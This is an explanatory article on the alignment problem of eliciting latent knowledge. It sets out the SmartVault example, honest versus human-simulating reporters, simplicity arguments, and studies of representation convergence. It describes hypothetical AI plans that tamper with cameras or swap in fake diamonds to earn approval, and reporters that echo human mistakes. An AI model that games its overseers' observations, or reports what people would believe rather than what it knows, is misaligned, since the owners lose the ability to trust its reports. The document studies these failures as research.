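# Training a model to report what it knows, and why it may learn to imitate human answers instead

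## How a model is trained to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The problem is how to train an AI system to report facts that it has worked out and that its users cannot see for themselves. A model that predicts share prices or the next minute of camera footage usually has to work out a lot about the world to make its prediction. But it is trained to output only the prediction, so the rest stays inside the model as numbers that nobody can simply read off.

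To train a model to report what it knows, people gather questions whose answers they are sure of and fine-tune the model on them (that is, continue its training on a smaller and more specific set of examples). They hope that the model will then also report what it knows on questions nobody can check. The main objection is that a model could pass this training by predicting what a person would say. Its answers would match honest reports as long as the person is right, but when something fools the person, the model would repeat the person's mistake.

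The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) described roughly this problem in *Inaccessible Information*. He imagined a model that predicts very well what Alice will say next. Anyone can check its predictions against what she says. But the model may get them right by representing her thoughts in some detail, and it has no way of answering "What is Alice thinking?" In 2021 he described the remedy in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, calling it the "naive training strategy" and saying the idea was not new. Another of his posts that year, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, formalised one way it could fail. That December, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and discussed it at much greater length in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The accompanying announcement,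 *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues work through a single toy example. Someone keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

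The AI searches through plans, which are possible sequences of actions. Its main component is the *predictor*, a model that takes in the footage so far and a plan, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out that plan. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgments so that the system can score plans no person has looked at. The vault then carries out a plan whose predicted footage scores well. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan, and the best defences against a sophisticated robber may be too intricate for anyone to follow.

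Scoring the footage is also the weakness, because a plan can produce excellent footage while losing the diamond. It might swap the diamond for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account of the problem for general readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. An AI that could easily stop him might still score better by letting him continue, because the photograph earns the same approval as the diamond.

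The owner could install more cameras and point them at each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because it may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough. They also dislike the idea of the owner continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

They would rather get the information out of the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a robber has left with it. Intuitively, its computation must have represented the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. (A predictor that always forecast a diamond would also get this case right, but it would be wrong whenever the camera showed a successful robbery.) The owner needs only a little of this information. If the answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is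 no, the owner can reject the plan without learning how the tampering works.

### The training scheme, step by step

Training starts with the predictor, before any questions are introduced. It learns from recorded episodes, each made up of earlier footage, the actions the vault took, and the footage that followed. Christiano and colleagues sketch one design, a variational autoencoder, which is a kind of model that compresses a situation into a list of numbers, *z*. One part of the model estimates *z* from the earlier footage and the actions, and another estimates it from the same information plus the later footage. A third part turns *z* into footage. Training penalises the model for differences between the two estimates and for giving a low probability to the footage that actually followed. Nobody specifies what the numbers in *z* should stand for.

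The *reporter* is a second output module, or "head", attached to the same network, so it shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. In the autoencoder version, the reporter takes *z* and a question in ordinary language and returns an answer.

The reporter needs labeled examples to learn from. People would mislabel many of the situations that baffle them, so they collect situations simple enough to be sure about. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a weak AI control the actuators, one whose actions people can fully understand by studying the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes try to tamper with the sensors, as long as the tampering is extremely obvious to the people watching.

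People then ask the reporter questions about these situations, using only questions they think have an unambiguous answer, and grade its answers. The grade is a *loss*, a number that is zero for a good answer and higher for a bad one. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure for neural networks, adjusts the reporter's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss.

Finally, the strong AI takes over the vault and proposes plans that nobody can understand, and the owner asks the reporter the same questions. The training data has no examples of this kind, for the reason just given. The reporter's answers therefore depend on how it generalises from situations people could judge to those they could not.

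The same approach applies beyond vaults. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes an AI whose main task is to make money for its owner, and which also learns to answer questions such as why Alice just wired $1,000 into the owner's account. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, Christiano wants it to mention the merger. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that the executives have been in talks for a month, he wants it to mention the talks too. The questions are about the world rather than the AI's reasons for its decisions, and the AI should answer them well using whatever knowledge it uses to do its task well.

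### Two reporters that pass the same training

To say precisely what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables, or nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which. One can use the net to compute how probable each value is given what one has observed. The person who supplies the labels reasons with a different Bayes net, which has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor may have no such node, and may instead have one for every position in space, recording what is there.

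The three admit that real neural networks are much messier than this. But they argue that an honest reporter seems possible in the tidy case, so a training scheme that fails there is flawed, and they doubt that messiness would make honesty any easier to train.

The *direct translator* is the intended reporter. It converts the values the predictor has computed into values for the person's nodes. To locate the diamond, it finds the predictor's position that contains the diamond and checks which of the person's categories that position falls under. Then it answers the question from the person's nodes. If the predictor's values place the diamond two streets away, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, regardless of what the footage shows.

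The *human simulator* uses only three things from the predictor: the earlier footage, the actions, and the predicted later footage. It feeds these into a copy of the person's reasoning and reports the conclusion, which is what the person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. The direct translator instead reports what the person should believe given what the predictor has inferred.

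*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* contains the same contrast in symbols. Let *s* be a possible history of the world, described in human terms. Let P be the probability that a person assigns to histories before seeing anything, and O(*s*) the observations that history *s* would produce. Given observations ω, an ideally careful person answers question *q* like this:

HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω))

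In words, the person works out which histories could have produced these observations, weighs them by how likely they are, and reads the answer off the result. The AI has its own histories *s*′, its own probabilities P′ and its own account O′ of what each history would look like on camera. With a correspondence *c* that turns the AI's histories into human ones, the answer people want is:

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω)))

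Only the second formula needs *c*. The first in effect converts the AI's histories into human ones indirectly, by working out what the AI's history would look like on camera and then what a person would conclude from that. This loses any information the camera doesn't capture. In Christiano's example, one history has a cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The AI's model distinguishes these histories. The correspondence *c* maps the first to "there is a cat" and the second to "the camera has been hacked", while the indirect conversion maps both to "there is a cat". The person in the formula makes no reasoning errors, so more care on their part would not help.

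In the vault, with the question "Is the diamond in the room?", the two reporters compare as follows.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails and the diamond stays | Yes | Yes | Included |
| A robber carries the diamond off in plain view | No | No | Included |
| The diamond goes, and the tampering with the camera is obvious | No | No | Included |
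| The diamond goes, and nobody could detect the tampering | No | Yes | Left out |

The table assumes that the predictor is right about the diamond, because a direct translator passes on the predictor's errors. The table also assumes that people label the easy cases correctly. If they do, as Cold Takes' *AI alignment research links* explains, truthful answers match a human judge's answers for as long as humans understand what is going on.

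The last row matters to the owner because asking questions adds no protection if the reporter is a human simulator. Any plan whose footage would fool a person also gets a reassuring answer, so the search for high-scoring plans would favour tampering just as it did before.

Christiano's earlier posts call the direct translator the "intended" policy and the human simulator the "instrumental" policy, although "instrumental" is a little broader. An instrumental policy gives whatever answer will get the lowest loss. If the loss measures agreement with human answers, that means predicting human answers, but with a different loss the policy would game that one instead.

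### What ARC means by "knowing"

All of this depends on what "know" means, and one can doubt whether models have beliefs to report. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define the word. They look for counterexamples, which are cases where a reporter gives an unambiguously bad answer even though the model knows better, and they list the features that would make such a case convincing.

The question should be about something definite in the world, and its right and wrong answers should be very different. That thing should have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model should be able to predict how people talk about it, including in hypothetical cases, so that nobody can blame a bad answer on a misunderstanding of the words.

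The remaining features concern the model's internal computation. Some part of it should reliably track the fact, and that tracking should improve the model's performance on its main task, both in general and on the particular input. Suppose a plan removes the diamond and puts a fake on the pedestal. A predictor that registered the removal but missed the replacement would wrongly predict an empty pedestal, so one that predicts something that looks like a diamond is using the replacement to get its answer. If its reporter then says the diamond is still in the room, it is hard to attribute the error to missing information.

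None of these features is strictly necessary for knowledge, and nobody has a test for them that works on an arbitrary network. For now, people must make the final judgment about what a network knows. Human judgment is good enough for ARC's purpose, because one clear failure is enough to show that a training scheme is inadequate, and the known schemes have clear failures. It would be less reliable for certifying that a particular reporter is honest.

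The requirements for a solution are fairly exact, even with this loose sense of "know". Training the new model should take about as much computation as training the original. It should run about as fast as the original and do the same task about as well. When someone asks it a question, it should never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another answer.

ARC wants reliable answers only to questions that already mean something to the person asking and that anyone who understood the situation would answer the same way. Christiano and colleagues call this "narrow" elicitation. For example, a model might represent the world as constantly shifting physical fields, with nothing that stays the same from one minute to the next, but it should still answer yes when someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If somebody has secretly swapped the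 chair for a lookalike, "it's the same chair and nothing has happened to it" is false. But if people who believed that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, asked a modern model whether there was miasma at a party, the right answer would be unclear, so ARC leaves such questions aside.

One reason is that arguing about borderline questions has little point while the available schemes fail on plain ones. The other is a conjecture that plain facts may be enough for safety. If people can find out whether they will be alive, healthy and free to think things over, they can leave the harder questions to their future selves. And if it is ambiguous whether the humans in a predicted future are alive, something has already gone wrong.

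This restriction means that an acceptable explanation can leave out the real cause. Suppose somebody asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. Under narrow elicitation, "it was random" would be an acceptable explanation, because the person asking has no better concept. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano writes that he at first expected this kind of loss to be a severe problem. He tentatively concluded that it is tolerable, because events people cannot understand do harm only through consequences they can understand.

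### What decides between the two reporters

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training set, so they have the same loss. Gradient descent works by reducing the loss, which cannot be used to tell which of the two is better. Adding more examples of the same easy kind does not change this. Testing the model on held-out examples, the usual precaution in machine learning, does not help either, because both reporters will pass any test made up of questions that people can answer. If some of the labels are wrong, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the errors.

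When the labels are correct, the outcome depends on *inductive bias*, a training process's tendency to pick one solution among several that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Astral Codex Ten compares the choice to a coin flip, which seems too strong given another example in the same essay. Suppose that an AI's training penalises it for killing humans, and that none of the humans in the training data has purple hair. Both "don't kill humans" and "don't kill humans unless they have purple hair" fit the data. Hardly anyone expects the AI to learn the second rule, which is more complicated for no benefit. Training processes do favour some solutions over others, and people can sometimes predict which.

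One way to make "more complicated" precise is *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify a model or a change to a model. We can then compare reporters by how many extra bits each takes to specify, given a trained predictor. A direct translator requires a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while a human simulator requires an account of how people reason, some of which the predictor may already contain. It is not clear in general which is shorter.

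Designers can also try to influence which reporter training produces by using a *regularizer*, a penalty added to the training loss to favour solutions with some property, such as small size or speed. Gradient descent then minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty. Since the two reporters have the same loss, training should favour the one with the lower penalty. For this to help, designers have to find a property that honest reporters have and human simulators lack, and that training can measure without the true answers to the hard questions.

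## The case for expecting honest answers

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote that he had talked about alignment with machine-learning researchers for seven years. His impression was that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some strategy that gets smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly. He called this part of the "consensus" optimism about alignment. He was relying on conversations rather than a survey, and "some strategy" could include much more than fine-tuning on easy questions. But the underlying hope is the same. If there is a simple way to turn what a model has worked out into ordinary language, a model that does so will score well on good training data, and gradient descent may well find it.

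Christiano had traditionally avoided the strategy, largely because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy. But he disagreed with the many alignment researchers who were very sceptical of the whole project. His disagreement was mainly about method, as he wanted to find the simplest case in which the problem is hard before concluding that it is.

There are at least four reasons to side with the optimists, and each rests on an assumption that could fail.

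### The honest rule looks simpler

"Answer as well as you can" sounds like a shorter instruction than "work out what a person would say, and say that". The second instruction seems to add an unnecessary step, included only because a person happened to write the labels. If training favours simple rules, the model should learn the first.

Simplicity probably does rule out reporters with arbitrary exceptions, much as it rules out the purple-hair rule. Christiano and colleagues set aside counterexamples of this kind because they think realistic regularization would eliminate them. The human simulator is harder to rule out because it applies one procedure to every question, and its mistakes on the hard cases follow from that procedure.

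The argument assumes the rule that is shorter in English is also shorter when encoded in the network's parameters. That isn't obvious, because "as well as you can" has to stand for a complete mapping from the predictor's numbers to human concepts. The argument also assumes the labels are correct.

### The predictor has already done the work

The reporter shares the predictor's computation, so it doesn't have to work out what happened in the robbery from scratch. Christiano and colleagues therefore found it "prima facie plausible" that training on easy questions would generalise to honest answers on harder ones, since translating the predictor's existing understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. In the best case, a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and the reporter only has to learn which one. In a slightly worse case, the reporter might have to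 check whether two particular values are equal.

A human simulator discards most of this and then has to infer what happened all over again from the predicted footage. It seems strange for an efficient training process to produce such a model.

The argument depends on the assumption that the predictor represents the fact in a form the reporter can find, and that this form is the same in easy and hard cases. Suppose a predictor tracked the diamond with one set of numbers in ordinary robberies and a different set when somebody had hacked the camera. A reporter could learn to read the first set perfectly without ever detecting the second. Researchers can test part of this assumption with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to read out a property such as whether a statement is true.

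### Imitating a person takes a lot of machinery

A human simulator has to model everything the person would use to answer the question, including how people think their concepts are related, but a direct translator can ignore those relations.

The gap between the translator and the human simulator is widest for a reporter that answers just one question. If the owner only asks where the diamond is, the translator needs only a few facts about how the predictor represents diamonds and places. The human simulator still needs nearly everything it did before, because a person's opinion about the diamond depends on what they believe about cameras, robbers and much else. Christiano and colleagues suggest that even one trustworthy narrow reporter might be useful, since designers could then train a general reporter to agree with it.

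The translator also has an advantage in running time. A human simulator has to run the person's whole chain of inference to answer a single question, while the translator can look the answer up. This advantage might grow with the model, because a bigger predictor does more inference and the translator can reuse the results. A simulator trying to draw the best conclusions it can from the footage has to do its own inference.

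The argument assumes that the reporter has to build its own model of a person, but if the predictor already contains one, the reporter may be able to reuse it with little added work. The argument also assumes that translation stays easy as the predictor grows. Less obviously, it assumes that the training questions are hard enough to require a detailed model of a person. People label only the situations they find easy, and a crude model of a person might predict those labels well. Christiano and colleagues similarly point out that the direct translator may have no speed advantage if the inference problems in training are not too hard.

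### Large models may form the concepts people have

Translation is short if the predictor already has something like the concept of a diamond. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives one reason to expect that it would. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth writes that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than a full description. A diamond contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone across the room can get by with its position, size and shape. The hypothesis adds that human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones.

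One comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* separates two versions of the claim. The weaker version is that abstractions are useful, so a good predictor will have some. The stronger version is that they are unique, so a good predictor will have the same ones we do. Only the stronger version makes alignment much easier, and the commenter takes the existence of competing scientific schools as evidence against it. The commenter is still optimistic that a model with enough useful abstractions would have ours among them. This would help the reporter less, because training would still have to pick out our abstractions from the others.

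*The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence* put Wentworth's confidence in the hypothesis at about 70%. A first-person reply, apparently his, said this figure covered both the hypothesis and the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and raised it to at least 85%. The reply expressed less confidence that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, but this matters little here because the vault's owner is asking about a diamond.

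*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) now gives the idea some mathematical support. It considers two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one reasoner's variables meet certain conditions, they must be a function of the other's. The result still holds if the conditions are met only approximately. Without further constraints, no more general conditions would guarantee such a function.

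This is encouraging, but two gaps remain in applying the theorem to the SmartVault. The theorem assumes that both parties predict equally well, while the strong predictor is worth questioning because it predicts things its owner can't. The theorem also shows that a translation exists, but does not establish whether it is short or whether gradient descent would find it.

### Are models in fact converging?

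The experimental case comes mostly from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main test uses pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each picture, they find the other pictures nearest to it in the vision model and the captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of those captions that belong to the neighbouring pictures.

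The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on many tasks also resembled one another more closely than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues offer three explanations: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, large models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions, more strongly as they get bigger.

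If they are right, moving between two well-aligned representations should take only a simple function, which is what a direct translator needs. They cite Merullo and colleagues (2022), who connected a vision model to a language model with only a single linear map and got good captions and answers about images.

But the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain. The score is well above chance, since two unrelated representations would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, according to a formula in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

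Gröger and colleagues' main contribution is a correction for two ways large models can look alike by accident. Wider networks, which use more numbers per input, score higher on some measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the chance of a high score for the best match, the figure researchers usually report. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures, recomputed the best match each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

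They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one popular measure, which compares all the similarities between inputs at once, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which things are close to which, but found little evidence that the models agree about the overall layout.

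In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) say they think this goes too far. They show that correcting a maximum over many layers can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its sign, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

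They also revisit a finding by Koepke and colleagues (2026) that neighbour agreement collapses when researchers use more test inputs. They find that at least part of the collapse comes from keeping the number of neighbours fixed. In a bigger collection, the ten nearest inputs are closer together, so the test requires agreement on finer distinctions.

So the local agreement looks real, but it is much less clear what the models agree about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and was strongest on hard problems where the models'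 reasoning failed. A reporter needs the predictor's conclusions, so this similarity is in the wrong layers for it. Networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so much of the similarity may come from shared architecture or from flaws in the measure.

These experiments also mostly compare models with other models, whereas the vault case requires translation between a model and a person. Huh and colleagues discuss similarities with human brains and human judgments of colour, but they note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence on its own. They also say that special-purpose systems may not converge, and a predictor trained to forecast footage from one building might be such a system. The vault's predictor forecasts the consequences of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes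 convergence in models of that kind as largely unexplored.

Most importantly, ordinary pictures and captions contain very few cases where a convincing appearance hides a different reality. A model could agree with people about nearly all of Wikipedia and still represent a hacked camera in a way that no person would recognise. The evidence makes a short translation more plausible for everyday objects in everyday situations, but the optimist has to assume that it stays short in strange ones.

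### Easy at any level, or easy for long enough

Christiano and colleagues describe two beliefs behind optimism about alignment in practice. One is that getting honest reports will turn out to be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. Fine-tuning on easy questions may be enough, or another method may work, such as reading a network's internal computation directly. On this view, cases where a model's concepts are hard to translate never really come up.

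Others accept that this will become a problem for superintelligent systems but expect to avoid it by training only weaker systems, using methods that break tasks into pieces small enough for people to understand. Those weaker systems could then help to reach a safer position, for instance by solving alignment themselves. Christiano and colleagues had not spoken to anyone who expected the problem to be real but was content never to fix it.

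Anyone who thinks honesty is easy at every level of capability needs translation to stay short as models improve. Huh and colleagues' prediction that bigger models converge more strongly may not support this view, because if the models are converging on an accurate account of the world, they may eventually stop using human concepts. People who want to question only weaker systems can accept that, as long as the models' concepts match human ones for long enough.

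In exchange, they have to know when to stop. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to develop another. They would also have to be able to hold back. If systems that choose incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, there will be strong incentives to build them, whether or not anyone can get honest answers out of them. ARC therefore looks for a scheme that works however the model thinks, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that one exists.

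## The case for imitation when the model already predicts people

A predictor that forecasts events in the world usually has to forecast what people will do, and much of what people do is talk and write. It may therefore already contain a working model of people, in which case a reporter that simulates human answers wouldn't need to build a complex one of its own. Christiano argued in 2021 that this could make a human simulator a smaller addition to the predictor than an honest reporter, instead of a larger one. He wrote that this might be a fairly unimportant special case of alignment or one of its core difficulties.

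### One lookup or many rules

Christiano imagines a model that is given several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" People answer questions about what happened after the model's video ends, and the model trains on the video, the questions and these answers.

If the world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, a direct translator needs rules that turn that prediction into a report of blackmail. A human simulator has the same world model but gets its answers from a different part.

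To predict Alice's evening, a model needs some representation of what she wants, what she has noticed and what she will say. The people who label the training data are people too, so a good enough world model can also predict the answers they will write down. The reporter can then get a low loss by looking up the world model's prediction of what goes into the training set. For this it needs only a *pointer*, the information that picks out that part of the world model.

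The direct translator needs more than one lookup, because it must identify which patterns in the world model count as a train, a home, blackmail, or anything else a question might mention. Christiano thought that doing this naively would mean encoding the whole meaning of natural language, much of which won't compress into a short rule. He was unsure whether a more compact version could avoid the simulator's faults. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he described the contrast as one between reusing machinery the AI already has and building new machinery.

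The honest translator needs more space than the simulator because its rules repeat information the world model already contains. A world model that can predict conversations, for example, already contains a good deal about how people use the word "blackmail". The simulator saves this space by using the model's predictions of what people would say, but it also reproduces their errors.

The argument works even if every training label is correct. Christiano treated mistakes in the labels as a separate reason to expect imitation.

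### What a gap of 9,000 bits would do

Christiano illustrated the comparison with invented figures, in which the world model takes a trillion bits to specify, imitation takes 1,000 more, and honest answering takes 10,000 more.

A *simplicity prior* gives each model a probability before any data comes in, and halves that probability for every extra bit the model takes to describe. If L(M) is the length of model M in bits, then after seeing training data D:

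P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) × 2^(−L(M))

The simulator and the translator give the same answers on the training set, so P(D | M) is the same for both. The trillion bits for the world model also cancel, because both need them. This leaves:

P(simulator | D) / P(translator | D) = 2^(−1,000) / 2^(−10,000) = 2^9,000

The two models differ in length by less than one part in a hundred million, but the imitating model's prior probability is higher by a factor with 2,710 digits, which practically rules out the honest model.

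These odds are so extreme that the outcome depends almost entirely on which model is shorter. If the pointer took 11,000 bits instead of 1,000, the same prior would favour honesty by a factor of 2^1,000. Christiano's figures show that even a small difference in length would be decisive, but they are not evidence about which model is shorter.

These numbers are also small in everyday terms. At eight bits per character, 1,000 bits is 125 characters, or about one sentence, which could plausibly tell a well-informed reader where to look for the labels. The honest reporter's 10,000 bits come to 1,250 characters, far too few to define the words of English. If the honest reporter has to spell out its translation rules, the true gap could be much bigger than 9,000 bits. But neither reporter is written in English, and the sentence that locates the labels might be much longer in the predictor's terms.

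The gap could be just as large if every labeler were scrupulously truthful. When one reader took Christiano's argument to mean that honest people are rare, Christiano replied that a truthful person's answer differs from the model's honest answer whenever the person is mistaken.

### What has to be short

People often worry that training will find the "shortest modification" of the predictor that fits the labels. The length of a modification is L(R | W), the number of bits needed to describe the reporter R given the trained predictor W. A model of human psychology might take billions of bits to write from scratch but still add almost nothing to L(R | W) if W already contains one.

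The comparison changes slightly if the predictor and the reporter learn together. Their combined length then matters, and training can reshape the world model to make one of the reporters shorter. Christiano and colleagues think that with joint training, the reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. By a standard result, switching from one programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Theorists can usually ignore this amount because they compare very long descriptions. Here the gap is only about a kilobyte, and a translating program could easily be longer. Whether the simulator is shorter could therefore depend on the language, and nobody has a convincing account of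 which language a neural network "uses".

### From the shortest change to the one training finds

Gradient descent never counts bits, so a further argument is needed to get from "the simulator is shorter" to "training will produce the simulator".

Christiano's suggestion was to think of training as regression with a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters. If θ is the list of parameters and θ₀ their starting values, training roughly minimises:

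Loss(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The second term is the squared distance between the new parameters and the old ones, weighted by λ. It approximates training reasonably well because gradient descent starts at θ₀ and tends to stop at a solution nearby. The approximation is exact for linear regression with more parameters than data points, in the sense that gradient descent from θ₀ ends at the nearest parameters that fit the data. In a deep network, the effect of changing one parameter depends on all the others, so the approximation gets worse the further training goes.

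Readers of the argument were puzzled by the mixture of distances and bits. One asked how a process that slides through a continuous space could be "spending bits" at all, and why a step of a given size should be worth the same amount of information in every direction. There is a partial answer. Penalising squared distance is mathematically the same as assuming a bell-curve prior centred on θ₀:

log P(θ) = −‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2σ² + constant

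Once we choose the width σ, a distance corresponds to a number of bits, but only in a particular code, where one big change takes more bits than many tiny ones. A programmer counting the length of a patch would use a very different code.

The two codes can easily favour different reporters. Suppose reporter A fits the data by changing one parameter by 10, and reporter B fits it by changing a hundred parameters by 0.5 each. The squared distance is 100 for A and 25 for B, so the penalty favours B. Describing A requires naming one parameter out of, say, a billion, which takes about 30 bits, and giving its new value, which might take another 10. Describing B requires doing this for a hundred parameters, which takes about 4,000 bits instead of 40, so a simplicity prior very strongly favours A.

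A pointer to the labels could be like A, which takes very little to describe but changes a few connections by a large amount. A translation could be like B, which slightly adjusts a great many existing connections. The reverse is also possible. Christiano acknowledged a related difficulty. A squared penalty is smaller when one change is split into two halves, but his bit-counting assumed that the split makes no difference. He said that a penalty on the absolute size of each change would suit the argument better.

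Whether an honest reporter or a human simulator is closer also depends partly on how the network happens to store what it has learned. In many networks, one can multiply all the weights going into a unit by ten and divide all the weights coming out of it by ten without changing what the network computes. This may still change the distance to the nearest honest reporter or the nearest human simulator.

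The starting point probably matters more than any of this. When people fine-tune a language model that has only learned to predict human writing, θ₀ already produces roughly what a person would write. It needs little change to become a human simulator, and training may only have to determine which people it imitates. The argument applies most directly to this case, and less directly to the SmartVault, where the predictor outputs footage and the reporter starts out producing nonsense. Models already trained heavily to be truthful are different again, because fine-tuning no longer starts from a pure predictor of text.

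### Do networks prefer simple functions anyway?

Training might favour short descriptions for a reason unrelated to distance. Many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. On one account of why neural networks generalise, a simple function corresponds to far more settings than a complicated one, so a search through parameter space is much more likely to find a simple one. Gradient descent would then find something close to the simplest function that fits, even though it doesn't measure simplicity. Some theory and evidence support this account, and it explains why a network with far more parameters than training examples usually learns the pattern instead of memorising the examples.

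The account supports the premise that simplicity matters, but it does much less to show that training will favor the human simulator. It concerns how simple a function is from input to output, and neither reporter is at all simple as a function from raw video to answers. The pointer argument works only if the simulator is simple *given what the predictor has already computed*, and if the preference for simplicity survives when training starts from one particular trained network rather than from random parameters. Christiano said only that the simplicity prior had allowed the AI to learn something that people didn't understand, and he was not committed to it being a good prior.

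One could test more directly whether fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities a model already has. The first step would be to show that a pretrained model can recognise red, for example from its correct predictions of the colours of stop signs and strawberries. Then one could reward it for approaching red objects and check whether it uses that ability or learns another method.

But even if models nearly always reuse what they have, this wouldn't tell us which reporter a model will learn, because both reuse part of the predictor. The human simulator reuses its model of the labeler, while the direct translator reuses its model of the diamond, and that second kind of reuse was one of the main reasons for optimism. Testing the pointer argument would require a model that, before fine-tuning, could already track some fact and predict what a particular mistaken person would say about it. Researchers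 could then fine-tune it on cases where the person is right and see which ability it uses when the person is wrong.

### Yudkowsky's strawberry

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the argument in *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger* (2016), reaching the same conclusion in a different way. He considers an AI whose task is to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person, User1, puts various objects on the pedestal. Another, User2, watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The AI has to learn from the button presses what people want on the pedestal.

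Each button press is the last event in a chain. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 puts it on the pedestal, and User2 sees it, decides it is a strawberry, and presses the button. People mean to point at the strawberry, but the AI receives the button press. If the concept it learned was about User2's opinion, it could later succeed by making a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her. If the concept was about the button, it could succeed by making a small robot that presses it.

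Yudkowsky expects this because it makes the AI's predictions more accurate. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. To explain that label, the AI needs a model of everything that can cause the button to be pressed, not just a model of strawberries. The broader model also predicts the ordinary labels, because real strawberries are one of the things that make User2 press the button. He concludes that for a sufficiently intelligent AI, the best predictor of the labels will always include User2 and anything else that might press the button.

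In Yudkowsky's version, the model learns the bad concept because it fits better, even though it is more complicated. In Christiano's, both concepts fit equally well, and the model learns the bad one because it is simpler. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure complexity differently. Yudkowsky has in mind how complicated User2's psychology is to learn from nothing, while Christiano counts only how complicated it is to refer to once a predictor has learned it for other reasons. If both are right, a powerful predictor makes the imitation both simple to specify and accurate. Accuracy alone gives a weaker argument when mistakes are rare, since one mistake hardly justifies learning a much longer rule.

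Yudkowsky also suggests that an AI might understand strawberries during development but understand User2 only later. Its learned concept would look fine throughout testing, and problems would appear once the AI was intelligent enough for the more complicated causal model to separate the data better. A pointer could also appear late, because a reporter can't point to the predictor's model of the people who label until the predictor has one. A reporter's honesty with a weak predictor would then be poor evidence that a reporter trained with a stronger predictor would be honest.

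He considered having the AI stay close to what worked in training, for instance by always getting the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. He also considered having it ask people which concept they meant. The AI would have to ask by describing the alternatives, because experiments give the wrong answer. If it pressed the button to test whether the label depends on User2's opinion or only on the button, the result would favour the button.

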